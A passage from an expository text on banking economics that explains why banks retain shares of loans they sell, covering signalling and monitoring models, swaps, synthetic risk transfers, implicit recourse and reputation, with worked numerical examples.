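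### Where the predictions differ

Suppose the $97 loan is sound and repays $100 with a probability of 95 percent and $40 otherwise, whether or not the bank monitors it. The $94 loan repays $100 with a probability of 90 percent and $40 otherwise if the bank monitors it, which costs $3. If the bank doesn't monitor it, the loan always defaults and the holder gets $40. The table shows how much of each loan, and of a pool containing both, the bank keeps in the two theories.

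| What the bank sells | Share kept to secure effort | Share kept to show quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sound loan, worth $97 monitored or not | 0% | 76% |
| Risky loan, worth $94 if monitored and $40 if not | 5.6% | 0% |
| Pool of the two loans | 5.6% | 61% |

If the share is there to secure effort, the bank has no reason to keep any of the sound loan, just as the firms with the most capital in Holmstrom and Tirole's model borrow without a monitor. But if the share is there to show quality, the sound loan is the one the bank mostly keeps. The theories differ here only when buyers can't see for themselves that the loan is sound. If the borrower is a famous and obviously solvent company, the bank would sell the whole loan under either theory.

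The predictions for the risky loan are reversed. Monitoring adds $54 to its value, so the bank must keep 3/54 of it, or 5.6 percent. This share is small even though the loan depends entirely on monitoring, because effective monitoring requires only a small stake, as with Loan B. If monitoring cost $15 instead of $3, the share would be 28 percent. Holmstrom and Tirole suggest that venture capitalists hold much larger stakes than commercial banks because they oversee firms more closely.

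In the signalling model, the risky loan is the worse of the two, so the bank sells all of it for $94. But the loan is worth $94 only if someone monitors it. A bank with no stake would stop monitoring it, and the buyer would have paid $94 for a loan worth $40.

Ratings offer another way to tell whether a retained share certifies effort or quality. *Security Design with Ratings* (Daley, Green and Vanasco, 2020) finds that sellers rely less on retained shares to convey high quality when ratings are informative. A rating published on the day of the sale would not make the bank monitor the loan afterwards. So if banks keep less of a loan once it has a reliable rating, they were probably keeping the share to show quality.

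The form of the stake is less informative. A first-loss piece is a cheap way to give the bank an incentive to monitor. But a seller with private information would also keep that piece and sell the safest part of the cash flow, because the safest part is worth much the same whatever the seller knows, so buyers will pay a fair price for it. *Security Design in Non-Exclusive Markets* (Asriyan and Vanasco, 2024) describes selling ordinary debt and keeping the rest as a general result of the signalling literature.

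### Pools, and why a bank might keep bad loans

The bank must still keep 5.6 percent of the pool to have enough incentive to monitor, because the sound loan adds neither a monitoring cost nor a gain from monitoring. A stake in the risky loan alone would work as well and tie up less money.

Signalling costs the bank much more when it pools the loans. If it sells the two loans separately, it can sell all of the weaker one and 24 percent of the stronger, which earns it $1.17 more than keeping both. If it sells them as a pool, it has to keep 61 percent of each, including the weaker loan it could have sold in full, and it gains only 74 cents. DeMarzo (1997), in *The Pooling and Tranching of Securities*, calls this the information destruction effect, because a bank that sells a pool can no longer choose how much of each loan to sell.

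DeMarzo finds that pooling loans can still benefit the bank if it divides the pool into layers. If the pool contains many loans whose remaining risks are largely independent, the bank can create a nearly riskless senior claim, which buyers can value without knowing what the bank knows. There is no such benefit if those risks all move together.

In these models, the bank never chooses to keep a bad loan that it could sell individually. Bougheas and Worrall (2018) wanted to explain why some banks seem to have done so. In *Portfolio Sales and Signaling*, they extend DeMarzo and Duffie's model to a bank that has two loans and can commit to terms of sale before it learns how good the loans are.

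Suppose 60 percent of loans are worth $97 and the rest $94. The bank would like to sell every loan at the average price of $95.80, but if it found that a loan was good, it would rather keep it, because the loan would be worth $96.03 to the bank. Bougheas and Worrall's formulas imply that a bank with two loans does best by keeping 38 percent of the pair if the loans match, whether both are good or both are bad, and selling the whole pair if they are mixed. Buyers can't tell whether a matching pair is good or bad, so they value it at the average, about $192. That is only a dollar more than a mixed pair is worth, so the bank can signal the difference by keeping a fairly small share. About three in ten of the loans in which the bank keeps a share are bad.

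The arrangement would fail without the commitment, because a bank with two bad loans could pass them off as one good and one bad and make about a dollar more than under the agreed terms. But the commitment also means that a buyer can no longer infer from a retained share that the particular loan is good.

### What a share cannot certify

Even in the simpler signalling models, a large retained share may reflect the buyers' fears more than the loan's quality. When quality can take any value above some minimum, the fraction that the bank sells depends on the worst loan that buyers think possible, however rare. In such a model, a bank with a $94 loan sells all of it if buyers believe that no loan is worth less, but only 34 percent of it if they believe that a loan might be worth $93. DeMarzo acknowledges that this sensitivity is a worrying feature of signalling models. In a later model of portfolio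 sales, DeMarzo, Frankel and Jin (2020) find that retention increases with the quality of the assets or with the gap between what the seller and the buyers know.

Buyers also cannot tell from a retained share whether the bank is good at monitoring. Holmstrom and Tirole assume that any monitor that pays the cost can stop the owner from choosing the more tempting bad version of the project. But the incentive constraint only requires the bank to believe that its monitoring works. Suppose a bank keeps a third of the original $100 loan and spends $1 on monitoring that it expects to add $3 to the loan's value, but its staff cannot recognize a firm in trouble. The loan is still worth only $94. Buyers who paid $64.67 for two-thirds of it lose $2, even though the bank made the effort that its stake was supposed to secure.

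Leland and Pyle are more optimistic, suggesting that the organizers of a financial firm signal how good its information is when they invest in its shares. This is plausible if the organizers can judge their own information, but overconfident ones would invest just as much. Experts can disagree even when they risk their own money. DeMarzo cites a study of an auction of mortgage-backed securities in which all the bidders were sophisticated investors or investment banks, yet the winning bid was on average more than 17 percent above the median. The study attributes the spread mainly to differences in what the bidders knew about the securities' value. The bidders were confident enough in their valuations to risk money on them, but the valuations were too far apart for all of them to be accurate.

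## Whether the seller can be held to its share

A retained share gives the bank a reason to monitor the loan only while the bank keeps that share. In the example of the $100 loan, the bank sold two-thirds for $64.67 and kept the rest, but the next day it would want to sell the rest too.

If nobody can see who is selling, buyers who believe that the bank is still monitoring will pay $32.33 for the last third. The bank then saves $1 by not monitoring and 33 cents in funding costs, so it is $1.33 better off. Its buyers have paid a total of $97 for a loan that is now worth $94.

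Buyers can work this out too. If they expect the bank to sell everything, they will pay $31.33 for the last third. The third is worth the same to a bank that keeps it and pays for monitoring, but selling saves the 33 cents in funding costs, so the bank sells. The buyers of the first two-thirds foresee this and also pay the unmonitored price. The bank ends up with $95, including the funding costs it saves. It would do better to keep the whole loan for $96, so it does not make the partial sale that would have left it with $96.67 if buyers had trusted it to keep the last third.

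A larger stake would not solve the problem, because a bank that kept half of the loan would gain $1.50 by secretly selling that half at the monitored price. Parlour and Winton (2010) apply similar reasoning in *Laying off Credit Risk* to banks that secretly insure their loans. If insurers thought that a bank was insuring only part of a loan, they would take this as a good sign and offer cheap insurance, and the bank would then insure all of it. The bank lacks a way to commit to not selling or hedging its share later.

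### Selling in full view

In the model of Hu and Varas, the bank sells even when everyone can see how much of the loan it holds at any moment, though more slowly than it would if its holdings were hidden.

The loan in the model matures at an unpredictable date. The bank learns how much monitoring will cost only on that date, and it monitors if its share of the gain covers that cost. A bank with a larger share is therefore more likely to monitor. The bank's capital costs more than investors' money, so it always has some reason to sell.

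Hu and Varas (2025) compare investors who lend alongside an all-equity bank, which earlier drafts called certification, with investors who lend through the bank by holding its short-term debt, which the drafts called intermediation. If the bank can commit to its share, the two arrangements are equivalent. A bank that sells 40 percent of a loan collects 60 percent of the repayment. A bank that keeps the whole loan but owes its own lenders 40 percent of the repayment also ends up with 60 percent, so it has the same reason to monitor.

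Without the commitment, the all-equity bank keeps selling. Each sale makes monitoring less likely and so reduces the value of the whole loan, but the bank bears the loss only on the part it still holds. Earlier investors, who have already paid, bear the rest. Hu and Varas compare the bank to a monopolist selling a durable good, who has a reason to cut the price once the customers willing to pay the most have bought. Customers who foresee the cut will not pay the high price.

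The bank sells gradually because the price depends on how fast buyers expect it to sell. If they expected no more sales, they would pay so much that the bank would want to sell immediately, but if they expected very fast sales, they would pay so little that it would rather wait. The bank therefore sells at the pace that makes it indifferent between selling and holding.

That pace is easy to calculate in a special case in Hu and Varas, where an unmonitored loan never pays anything and all monitoring costs up to some maximum are equally likely. Their formula implies that the bank's share shrinks at a yearly rate equal to the extra cost of its capital. If that extra cost is five percentage points, a bank that starts with the whole loan still holds about 78 percent of it after five years. If the loan lasts five years on average, buyers who foresee the sales will pay only 80 percent of what they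 would pay if the bank could promise to hold its share.

The bank's expected profit from selling is the same as if it had held its initial share until the loan matured, because the lower price cancels the savings on capital. If an unmonitored loan has some value, the bank eventually sells everything it has left in one sale, after a delay buyers cannot predict.

Letting the bank sell its loan reverses some of Holmstrom and Tirole's advice to borrowers. In their model, the bank cannot sell and its capital is expensive, so the borrower uses as little of that capital as possible. In Hu and Varas's model, a borrower who wants to raise as much as possible has the bank start with the entire loan, because the bank then takes longest to sell off its stake.

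### How short-term debt disciplines a bank

A bank that finances its loans with short-term debt behaves differently because its lenders can change their terms. Suppose again that one more sale would end the monitoring of the $100 loan and reduce its value by $3. A bank that has already sold two-thirds of the loan bears $1 of that loss, and its buyers bear the other $2. A bank that owns the whole loan and has borrowed against it overnight must renew its debt the next day. Its lenders see the sale and charge a higher rate to cover the added risk, so the bank bears the full $3.

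Hu and Varas find that such a bank never sells. If it came to hold slightly less than the whole loan, it would buy back the rest. The result depends on the debt maturing before the loan. If the bank could trade only once before the loan matured, selling part of the loan and borrowing against it would again be equivalent.

Earlier theories of short-term debt relied on the fear of a run, in which lenders who withdraw first are repaid in full and the others are not. In Hu and Varas's model, all lenders receive the same amount if the bank fails, so nobody gains by withdrawing first. The changing interest rate is enough to discipline the bank.

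The debt gives the bank less reason to monitor, because the bank keeps only what remains of the borrower's repayment after paying its own creditors. Hu and Varas therefore predict that the all-equity bank monitors more at first, while it still has most of the loan, and less later. Some borrowers would choose the all-equity bank even though it raises less money for them, because they prefer to be monitored less.

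The discipline also requires lenders who watch the bank's holdings and can quickly change the interest rate they charge. A bank that issues only long-term debt sells its loans down just as the all-equity bank does. A bank with a large share of its loan does the same if the government subsidizes enough of its interest cost, for example through deposit insurance. The model therefore fits an ordinary high-street bank poorly. Hu and Varas have in mind shadow banks, which make loans as banks do but borrow from a few well-informed institutions. These lenders have to check the bank's books constantly, which Diamond's depositors never had to do, so delegation saves less work than it was supposed to.

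### When selling down is part of the plan

In the model of Gryglewicz and colleagues, the lender also sells its share gradually, but it does so as part of the best possible contract. The main difference is that their contract fixes the schedule of sales in advance, and the lender can bind itself to follow it. Buyers know from the start how much the lender will hold at each date, and they pay accordingly. The lender cannot make an extra sale at the expense of earlier buyers.

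The two models also differ in the work that the lender does. Hu and Varas deliberately leave out screening, while Gryglewicz and colleagues include both screening and monitoring. To see why this matters, consider what happens in their model when buyers can observe one of the two:

- If they can observe screening but not monitoring, the lender should keep a constant share until the loan ends, because it has the same need for an incentive every day.
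- If they can observe monitoring but not screening, the lender should keep the entire loan until a fixed date and then sell all of it.

When both are hidden, the best schedule combines the two patterns, and the seller's share falls over time toward the level that monitoring alone would justify.

In Hu and Varas's model, too, a falling share can be best for everyone together, given that the bank monitors only when its share makes this worthwhile. In their special case, the best share can rise or fall over time, but it always approaches one-half. For one choice of values, with capital again costing the bank five points extra, it falls from 70 percent at the start to about 55 percent after 20 years. A bank that started at 70 percent without a commitment would by then be down to 26 percent. Selling down to the best share saves enough expensive capital to justify the weaker monitoring. The bank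 sells more than that because other people bear part of the loss from weaker monitoring.

Gryglewicz and colleagues also examine a lender that cannot commit, which sells gradually until its share reaches a threshold and later sells whatever is left. They report that sales follow much the same pattern as under the contract if the threshold is below 100 percent. If the threshold is above 100 percent, the lender sells the whole loan on the first day and neither screens nor monitors.

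When investors do not discount the future, the threshold is twice the product of three numbers: the parameter for the cost of monitoring, the extra cost of the lender's capital and the default rate of an unmonitored loan. In the example Gryglewicz and colleagues use to illustrate their contract, these are 9, 0.1 and at least 0.76, so the threshold is at least 137 percent. Without a commitment, the same lender that screens, monitors and sells down slowly under the contract would do no work.

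### Keeping the loan and selling the risk

A bank can also give up its stake in a loan without selling the loan. With a credit default swap, it pays a regular fee to an investor who agrees to cover its loss if the borrower defaults. The bank still owns the loan and keeps the control rights, such as the right to enforce covenants or demand early repayment.

The third of the $100 loan that the bank kept pays $33.33 if the borrower repays and $13.33 after a default, so the bank needs $20 of cover to insure it fully. An investor who expects the bank to monitor the loan charges $1 for this cover, 5 percent of $20. Once insured, the bank receives $33.33 whatever happens, so spending $1 on monitoring would gain it nothing. Its effective α in the incentive constraint has fallen to zero, although its recorded share is still a third. An investor who understands this charges $2, which leaves the bank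 in the same position as if it had sold the share at its unmonitored value.

A credit default swap can be worse than a loan sale for the borrower's other creditors. In Parlour and Winton's model, a loan sale transfers the control rights to the buyer, who can then monitor in the bank's place. (An assignment may transfer these rights, but an ordinary participation does not.) With a swap, the bank keeps the control rights but has no reason to use them, while the investor who now has a reason to monitor lacks those rights.

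The buyer of a loan monitors less efficiently than the bank, because only the bank knows which loans need monitoring. Suppose monitoring costs $1 and adds $3 to a loan that needs it but nothing to one that does not. If half of the loans on sale need monitoring, the expected gain from monitoring each loan is $1.50, which exceeds the cost, so the buyer monitors them all and wastes $1 on each sound loan. If only a quarter need it, the expected gain is 75 cents and the buyer monitors none. Parlour and Winton therefore find that monitoring is excessive for risky loans, which banks sell outright. For safer loans, swaps and sales can coexist when capital is expensive, and there is too little monitoring.

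### Synthetic risk transfers

Swaps on a single company are practical mainly for large borrowers. In a synthetic risk transfer, a bank instead buys protection on a whole pool of loans, which can include undrawn credit lines and loans to small private firms. The investor, usually a private fund, covers the first losses on the pool up to a limit. The bank keeps the loans and bears any losses above the limit. Banks use these transfers mainly to manage capital and credit risk, according to *Synthetic risk transfers* (2026) by the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors.

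The market has grown quickly. *Recycling Risk* (Cortes, Fernandez Dionis and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, puts the loans that banks had covered in this way since 2016 at more than $1 trillion. In the euro area, the outstanding stock of corporate loans under such protection rose from about €60 billion at the end of 2018 to more than €300 billion by mid-2024, according to transaction-level data in *Synthetic, but how much risk transfer?* (Osberghaus and Schepens, 2026). In November 2026, the European Central Bank warned about banks' dependence on investors who were by then protecting about €630 billion of loans, according to *ECB warns of growing risks from €630bn synthetic credit transfer market* (Jakubowski, 2026). That figure may cover more kinds of loan than the €300 billion, so comparing the two does not give a reliable growth rate. Reggiori Wilkes,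 in a news story on the Basel Committee's findings, reports that listed European lenders have such protection on an average of about 12 percent of their corporate loans.

In the transactions that Osberghaus and Schepens examine, the investor typically covers all losses up to 15 percent of the pool's value, and the contract runs for nine years. Where they could observe the investor's return, it was between 7 and 13 percent a year. Newer transactions seem to have lower limits. IACPM, an association of credit portfolio managers, reports in its *Global SRT Bank Survey 2016-2025* (2026) that the average limit for 2025 was 7.1 percent in the European Union and 9.9 percent in a group of regions that includes North America.

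In most models of loan pools, the bank should keep the first-loss piece, but under these contracts it sells that piece. How much harm this does depends on the limit on the losses the investor covers. In the earlier example of a pool of 100 loans of $1 each, carelessness raised losses from zero to $1 in a normal year and from $5 to $9.75 in a downturn, for an average cost of $2.88. If an investor covers the first $7.10, a careless bank pays nothing in a normal year and $2.65 in a downturn, so carelessness costs it an average of $1.33. If the investor covers the first $9.90, carelessness costs the bank nothing.

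Osberghaus and Schepens find that banks pay less attention to loans whose risk they have transferred. They measure monitoring by how often a bank revises its internal estimate of a firm's chance of default. After a transfer, banks revise these estimates 12 to 28 percent less often, and 35 to 70 percent less often when they have transferred their whole exposure to a firm. The study compares these banks with other banks that lend to the same firm, and these firms with others that borrow from the same bank, so a change in the firm's own condition cannot easily explain the result.

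Revising an estimate is not the same as visiting a factory or enforcing a covenant, but Osberghaus and Schepens show that banks that revise more often predict defaults better. They also find that banks become less likely to record that a covered firm has deteriorated but no less likely to record that one has improved, as we would expect if they had stopped looking for problems.

Banks choose loans for which the rules demand a lot of capital relative to the risk. They are up to 70 percent more likely to include a loan when the borrower's revenue is just above €50 million, the threshold at which the capital requirement jumps but the borrower's riskiness should not. Banks do not seem to be getting rid of their worst loans, since the covered borrowers have slightly lower estimated chances of default than the average borrower. The main worry is therefore moral hazard after the transfer rather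 than adverse selection before it.

Some of the risk may also return to the bank through its loans to investors. Banks are 57 to 66 percent more likely to sell protection contracts to an investor they also lend to. If losses on the pool ruined such an investor, the bank could lose money on its loan to that investor. This would hardly restore the bank's incentive to watch any particular firm, and Osberghaus and Schepens describe the investors' borrowing as modest.

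### Making retention credible

Parlour and Winton argue that a clause in the loan agreement forbidding the bank to sell the loan can backfire. A bank that cannot sell but wants to shed the risk will buy a swap instead, and then nobody monitors the loan, whereas a buyer might have. To secure monitoring, the clause would also have to forbid hedging, and someone would have to be able to detect hedging.

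A temporary ban on selling, or lock-up, works better in Hu and Varas's model, which has no hedging. In the special case above, buyers paid 80 percent of what the loan would be worth to them with a permanent commitment. A one-year lock-up would raise this to about 84 percent and a five-year lock-up to about 93 percent. The benefit comes entirely from investors' willingness to lend more. The borrower has to put up with more monitoring, but in this special case borrower and lenders together always gain from a longer lock-up.

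The law can require sellers to keep a minimum share. US law, for example, requires 5 percent of many firms that package loans into securities. Hu and Varas find that a bank under such a rule still sells its stake gradually until it holds only the minimum. Buyers can therefore count on the bank to keep the minimum in the long run, but no more.

When trading is visible, the price falls as the bank sells, so the bank can no longer sell its whole stake to buyers who still believe in it. By itself, this only slows the selling. Visibility does more when observers can penalize the bank for selling, as its short-term lenders do by raising their rate. Investors who deal with the same lender repeatedly can also refuse to buy its next loan. Gryglewicz and colleagues find that a lender with enough future business to lose will therefore keep to its schedule without a binding contract.

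Each of these arrangements depends on knowing the bank's exposure after hedges, which a record of who owns the loan does not show. Parlour and Winton point out that the price of a credit default swap is public even when the trades are not. Outsiders can therefore tell whether a bank could cheaply insure a loan to a large company, but not whether it has done so. If the borrower was a small private firm with no swap market, outsiders could once assume that the lender still carried the risk. Synthetic transfers have weakened that assumption because they cover small loans too, with a median of only €150,000 in the European pools, and most of the contracts are private deals between two parties. The Basel Committee (2026) judges recent transactions more prudent than the securitizations that preceded the 2008 crisis. But *The rise and risks of synthetic risk transfers*, from the Bank for International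 Settlements, warns that information about them is so limited and fragmented that risks could build up undetected.

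## Unwritten promises to take back bad loans

A bank that has sold all of a loan has no share left to sell in secret, but it can still lose money if the borrower defaults. It may buy the bad loan back at its original price or replace it with a good one because buyers expect it to, though no contract requires it. This is called implicit recourse. *Special Purpose Vehicles and Securitization* (Gorton and Souleles, 2007) quotes US bank regulators' definition of it as the "provision of credit support, beyond contractual obligations".

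A buyer can sue a bank that refuses to honor a written guarantee, but not one that refuses to provide implicit recourse. A bank that keeps a share of a loan puts up the money at the start and automatically loses it after a default, whereas a bank that has made an unwritten promise decides whether to pay after the loss has occurred.

Banks have a strong reason not to write the promise down. Haubrich and Thomson explain that a loan sold with recourse stays on the seller's balance sheet. The buyer may not want a written promise either. The more recourse a contract gives, the more likely a court is to treat the sale as a loan to the bank secured by the assets. If the bank went bankrupt, its creditors could then claim assets that the buyer thought it owned. Gorton and Souleles conclude that the support has to be subtle and rare as well as unwritten.

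### The guarantee term

Gorton and Pennacchi include an unwritten guarantee in their model of loan sales, and the same term fits into the incentive constraint for a loan with two outcomes. Suppose buyers expect the bank to cover a fraction γ of their losses, and the bank is solvent, and so able to pay, with probability π. A default costs the buyers (1 − α)(X − C), of which the bank can expect to pay γπ. Monitoring makes a default less likely by Δ, so it saves the bank some of these payments as well as protecting its own share. The bank therefore monitors if

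[α + (1 − α)γπ] Δ(X − C) ≥ m.

In other words, α + (1 − α)γπ must be at least the share the bank would have to keep without a promise. For Loan A, that share was 25.6 percent. If the bank sells the whole loan and π is 0.9, γ must be at least 0.256/0.9, or about 28.5 percent. A default costs the buyers 0.65, so the bank must be ready to pay them 0.185. If it kept a tenth of the loan, it would have to cover only about 19 percent of the buyers' losses.

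If buyers believed the promise, the bank would make a profit of about 0.12, compared with 0.106 if it kept the required share. A monitored Loan A defaults only 4 percent of the time, so the promise would cost the bank less than 0.007 on average, and buyers would pay that much more for the loan. The bank would receive all of its cash at once and make as much as it would if buyers could check its monitoring.

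When a bank can choose how closely to monitor a loan, it uses the promise mainly to sell more of it. In the earlier example from Gorton and Pennacchi's model, the bank sold 70 percent of a $100 loan, and the expected loss from default was 50 cents. If buyers could expect the bank to cover a fifth of their losses, after allowing for the chance that it was insolvent, the model implies that the bank would sell about 91 percent and the expected loss would rise slightly, to 55 cents. These figures leave out the cost of offending regulators, which Gorton and Pennacchi assume grows with the size of the guarantee.

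They also assume that the bank's solvency is unrelated to whether the loan defaults. This is doubtful in a recession, when banks and borrowers get into trouble together. The incentive depends on the chance that the bank will be solvent if the loan defaults. If that chance is only 50 percent, the bank must promise to cover 51 percent of the losses on Loan A. If it is below 25.6 percent, even a promise to cover all the losses would not make the bank monitor.

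### Why a bank might keep its word

Gorton and Souleles study promises to investors in a special purpose vehicle, a legal shell with no employees that buys assets from its sponsor and pays for them by issuing debt. In their model, a bank has two projects and finances one of them through a vehicle. The bank's effort affects the projects' chances of success, but it chooses which one to sell to the vehicle after learning how they turned out. Investors therefore face both moral hazard and adverse selection.

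Suppose each of the two projects independently has a 90 percent chance of doing well. If only one is good, the bank keeps it, so the vehicle gets a good project only when both are good, which happens 81 percent of the time. Gorton and Souleles assume that investors will not lend on those terms. But if the bank takes over the vehicle's debt whenever its own project does well and the vehicle's does badly, investors lose money only when both projects do badly, which happens 1 percent of the time. The bank then makes the same profit as if it had assigned the projects before it knew the results.

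A bank that never intended to use a vehicle again would break this promise, because doing so would save it the whole shortfall on the vehicle's debt. A bank that wants to use vehicles in later years has to weigh that saving against the profit it would lose if investors refused to lend. In the simplest version of the argument, they refuse forever. Investors lose nothing by refusing, because they no longer expect support and the interest rate on offer looks too low without it.

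Loan A illustrates how much future business a bank needs for keeping its promise to be worthwhile. Suppose the loan lasts a year, and a bank that breaks its promise must go back to keeping a share of each loan, which reduces its profit on each later loan by about 0.015. The bank has a 90 percent chance of surviving each year and discounts the future at 5 percent, so a steady yearly profit is worth six times its annual amount. If the bank makes only one loan a year, breaking the promise costs it about 0.09 in future profits but saves it 0.185, so it breaks the promise.

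A bank that sells 100 of these loans a year has future profits of about 8.8 at stake. It will keep its promise unless at least 48 of them default at once. But if it starts to expect only 20 sales a year, it will refuse to pay once ten of the existing loans have defaulted, even though nothing about those loans has changed.

In *Confidence banking and strategic default* (Ordonez, 2018), the promise also depends on expectations about future profits, but issuers pay because they want a reputation for holding good assets, rather than because investors threaten to punish them. An earlier paper, *Confidence Banking* (Ordonez, 2010), describes financing based on reputation as cheaper than traditional banking but liable to collapse suddenly.

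Repeated dealing does not guarantee the promise will work. Gorton and Souleles acknowledge another equilibrium in which investors never lend to the vehicle. They also assume that everyone knows what happened in every earlier period, so investors can tell a bank that refused to pay from one that had no money. And the bank has to survive, because a failed bank can't support anyone and has no future business to protect.

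If investors rely on the bank's support, they should charge more when the bank itself is risky, even if the assets in the vehicle are equally good. Gorton and Souleles test this on securities backed by credit card loans. They look at the senior notes, which the trust repays first and which all had the top rating, AAA, when issued. Sponsors with the weakest credit ratings, Baa or Ba, paid about 0.46 percentage points more than sponsors rated AA. This is a large difference, since the average note paid just under half a point above the market rate.

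The comparison allows for fixed differences between trusts, so it mostly reflects changes in a sponsor's rating over time. The gap was slightly larger, at 0.51 points, once Gorton and Souleles also allowed for the notes' structure and the quality of the card loans. But even investors who expected no support could care about the sponsor, because it usually collects the payments from cardholders and its insolvency can force the trust to repay investors early. Gorton and Pennacchi looked for a similar link between the seller's risk and the price of individual business loans but found no clear evidence of one.

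### Credit card banks that paid

More direct evidence comes from banks that supported securities they had already sold. A credit card trust normally uses cardholders' repayments to buy new card balances from the bank. Its excess spread is the income left after interest to investors, servicing fees and bad debts. Gorton and Souleles give an example in which the card loans yield 18 percent, investors receive 7 percent, servicing costs 2 percent and bad debts take 5 percent, leaving an excess spread of 4 percent. If the spread is zero or negative for three consecutive months, the trust enters early amortization, meaning it stops buying new balances and starts repaying its investors.

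Higgins and Mason (2003), in *What Is the Value of Recourse to Asset Backed Securities?*, searched news reports from 1987 to 2001 for trusts whose ratings the agencies had confirmed after a period of weak performance. They found 17 cases of support by ten card lenders, involving about $35.5 billion of securities. Some lenders added better accounts to the pool or sold it new balances at a discount. Others put up more collateral or persuaded investors to waive the conditions for early amortization. First Union gave up its servicing fee on one trust.

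Investors generally welcomed the announcements. Higgins and Mason could measure the stock market's reaction to 14 of them, and over two days the sponsor's shares rose by an average of 1.0 percent more than market movements would predict. Shares in other card banks also rose, by 0.66 percent. Higgins and Mason suggest that a bank's willingness to pay showed investors that its troubles were temporary. The sponsors had done worse than similar firms before the announcement and tended to improve afterwards.

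Investors in the securities were less forgiving. When the sponsors returned to the market, they got much the same terms as before, but the average gap between issues around the time of support was more than four times as long as usual. For a comparison group of card lenders, the gap was about 2.3 times as long as usual, or about 1.5 times without one extreme case. Sears and AT&T each sold new securities the day after giving support, but then waited 411 and 317 days before selling more, roughly three times as long as usual.

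The banks that faced these delays had kept their word, so the delays seem to be a penalty for selling a pool that performed badly. The argument from repeated dealing assumes a further penalty for banks that refuse to pay, and no bank in the sample incurred it. Higgins and Mason found only two trusts that went into early amortization without support, and both sponsors, Republic Bank in Delaware and Southeast Bank, failed. If the threat of losing investors worked, we would expect no solvent bank to refuse.

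But the banks also had a more immediate reason to pay. After early amortization, a bank has to find another way to finance its customers' new card balances, and it may not have enough capital to keep them on its own books. AT&T's card bank managed card loans worth about 265 times the assets on its balance sheet. For such a lender, supporting the trust could be worthwhile even if investors would soon forget a refusal. The investors may have needed the support less than the bank did, since the two trusts that received no support both repaid their principal in full. A buyer of a single business loan can't put the same pressure on the bank, because a default on that loan does not cut off the bank's funding.

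### Weak banks and bad luck

The promise is worth least when the bank is weak, and weak banks may be the most eager to make it. Gorton and Souleles argue that vehicles are valuable because they avoid the costs of bankruptcy, which matter more to a risky bank. Among banks that securitized card loans, those with the weakest ratings had securitized about 3.4 percentage points more of their assets than they would have with an AA rating, though the estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The banks that actually gave support look healthier than other card banks. Higgins and Mason find that they were smaller but had higher returns on assets and more liquid assets. A buyer therefore has to judge both whether the bank will be able to pay and whether it will want to.

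A second objection is that the promise makes the bank pay for bad luck as well as for shirking. Even a bank that always monitors Loan A has to pay when the loan defaults anyway. It can't expect buyers to excuse it, because they can't tell a careful bank with unlucky borrowers from a careless one.

A retained share exposes a careful bank to bad luck about as much as the promise does. If Loan A defaults, the bank loses 0.167 on the required share or pays 0.185 under the promise. But the bank has already paid for its share, whereas it must find the cash for the promise after the default. Many loans default together in a recession, so the bank needs the most cash when it is hardest to raise. Bad luck can therefore leave even a careful bank unable to pay, which brings back the first objection.

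### Risk without capital

The third objection, from regulators, is that a bank that has sold its loans holds no capital against them, even if it intends to cover the buyers' losses. Higgins and Mason quote a stock analyst who wrote in 1997 that, when things went wrong, "the seller has always made up the difference". The analyst thought the banks were borrowing against their card loans and only pretending to sell them.

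In 1996 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, warned that a bank that supported securities after selling them would have to hold capital against the entire pool. Higgins and Mason found that none of the 17 cases led regulators or accountants to put loans back on a bank's balance sheet, but that there were no more open rescues after 1998. Regulators later questioned whether two banks had classified bad debts as fraud to keep them out of their trusts, which would be a less visible form of support. A capital penalty protects the bank's depositors but makes the promise more expensive to keep. If buyers stop believing in the promise as a result, the bank loses its reason to monitor.

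The rescues of 2007 and 2008 were much larger. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) examines conduits, which banks set up to hold assets lasting three to five years. The conduits financed these assets with commercial paper that usually matured within 30 days, so they had to keep selling new paper to repay the old. On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the extra interest on the conduits' overnight paper rose from 0.10 to 1.50 percentage points. The conduits' outstanding commercial paper fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December.

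Investors lost very little. By the end of 2008, 2.5 percent of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted. Acharya and colleagues estimate that commercial banks lost $68 billion to $204 billion, assuming the conduits' assets fell 5 to 15 percent in value.

Most of this support was a legal obligation, so it doesn't prove that banks honor unwritten promises. Under the most common arrangement, a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to pay off maturing paper unless the conduit's assets were already in default. Under the contracts' definition of default, the paper almost always matured first. Every investor with a liquidity guarantee got all of their money back.

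The conduits with weaker guarantees are more informative about unwritten promises. They included structured investment vehicles, which also issued longer-term debt that the bank did not insure. Acharya and colleagues find that these conduits had more trouble selling new paper and had to pay more interest on it. The strength of the guarantee would not have mattered if investors had trusted banks to cover every loss whatever the contract said. Investors in these conduits ended up with small losses. Some sponsors may have paid more than they had to, but in the panic investors evidently preferred guarantees they could enforce.

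The liquidity guarantees also show how little capital a bank could hold against risks it had supposedly sold. Under a rule requiring 8 percent capital, a bank needs $8 for every $100 of loans on its balance sheet. It needed at most a tenth of that, or 80 cents, for $100 of assets under a liquidity guarantee, and would need nothing for an unwritten promise. If the assets lost 5 percent of their value, honoring either the guarantee or the promise would cost the bank $5.

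Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that guarantees gave sponsors a reason to choose the conduits' assets carefully. But a bank that sells all of Loan A needs to cover only 28.5 percent of the losses to have enough incentive to monitor, whereas liquidity guarantees covered practically all losses. Acharya and colleagues conclude that an important motive was to avoid capital requirements. Among large commercial banks, those with less equity relative to their assets issued more asset-backed commercial paper. Banks in countries such as Spain and Portugal, where the guarantees did not reduce required capital, did not sponsor conduits.

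## Reputation in place of a stake

A bank that keeps no share of a loan and makes no promise about it can still lose money from a default if buyers respond by paying less for its next loan. According to Winton and Yerramilli, bankers in the two decades before the financial crisis usually gave this answer to people who worried about loan sales. But neglect is harder to punish than a broken promise. Investors can see whether a bank took back a bad loan as promised, but they can't tell from a default whether the bank monitored the borrower, because some well-monitored borrowers default too.

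### What a clean record is worth

In Winton and Yerramilli's model, a bank makes one loan each period, sells all of it and then decides whether to monitor. Each loan has new buyers, who look only at whether the bank's previous loan defaulted. If it didn't, the bank has a clean record, and buyers pay more for its new loan because they expect the bank to monitor more. They can't learn anything about the bank's character from its record, because every bank in the model would behave the same way in the same position.

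The current buyers have already paid when the bank decides whether to monitor, so only the next buyers can reward it. Monitoring costs m now and raises the chance of a clean record next period by Δ. Let V₀ be the value of the bank's present and future profits when it has a clean record, and V₁ their value after a default. With a discount factor of δ, the bank monitors if

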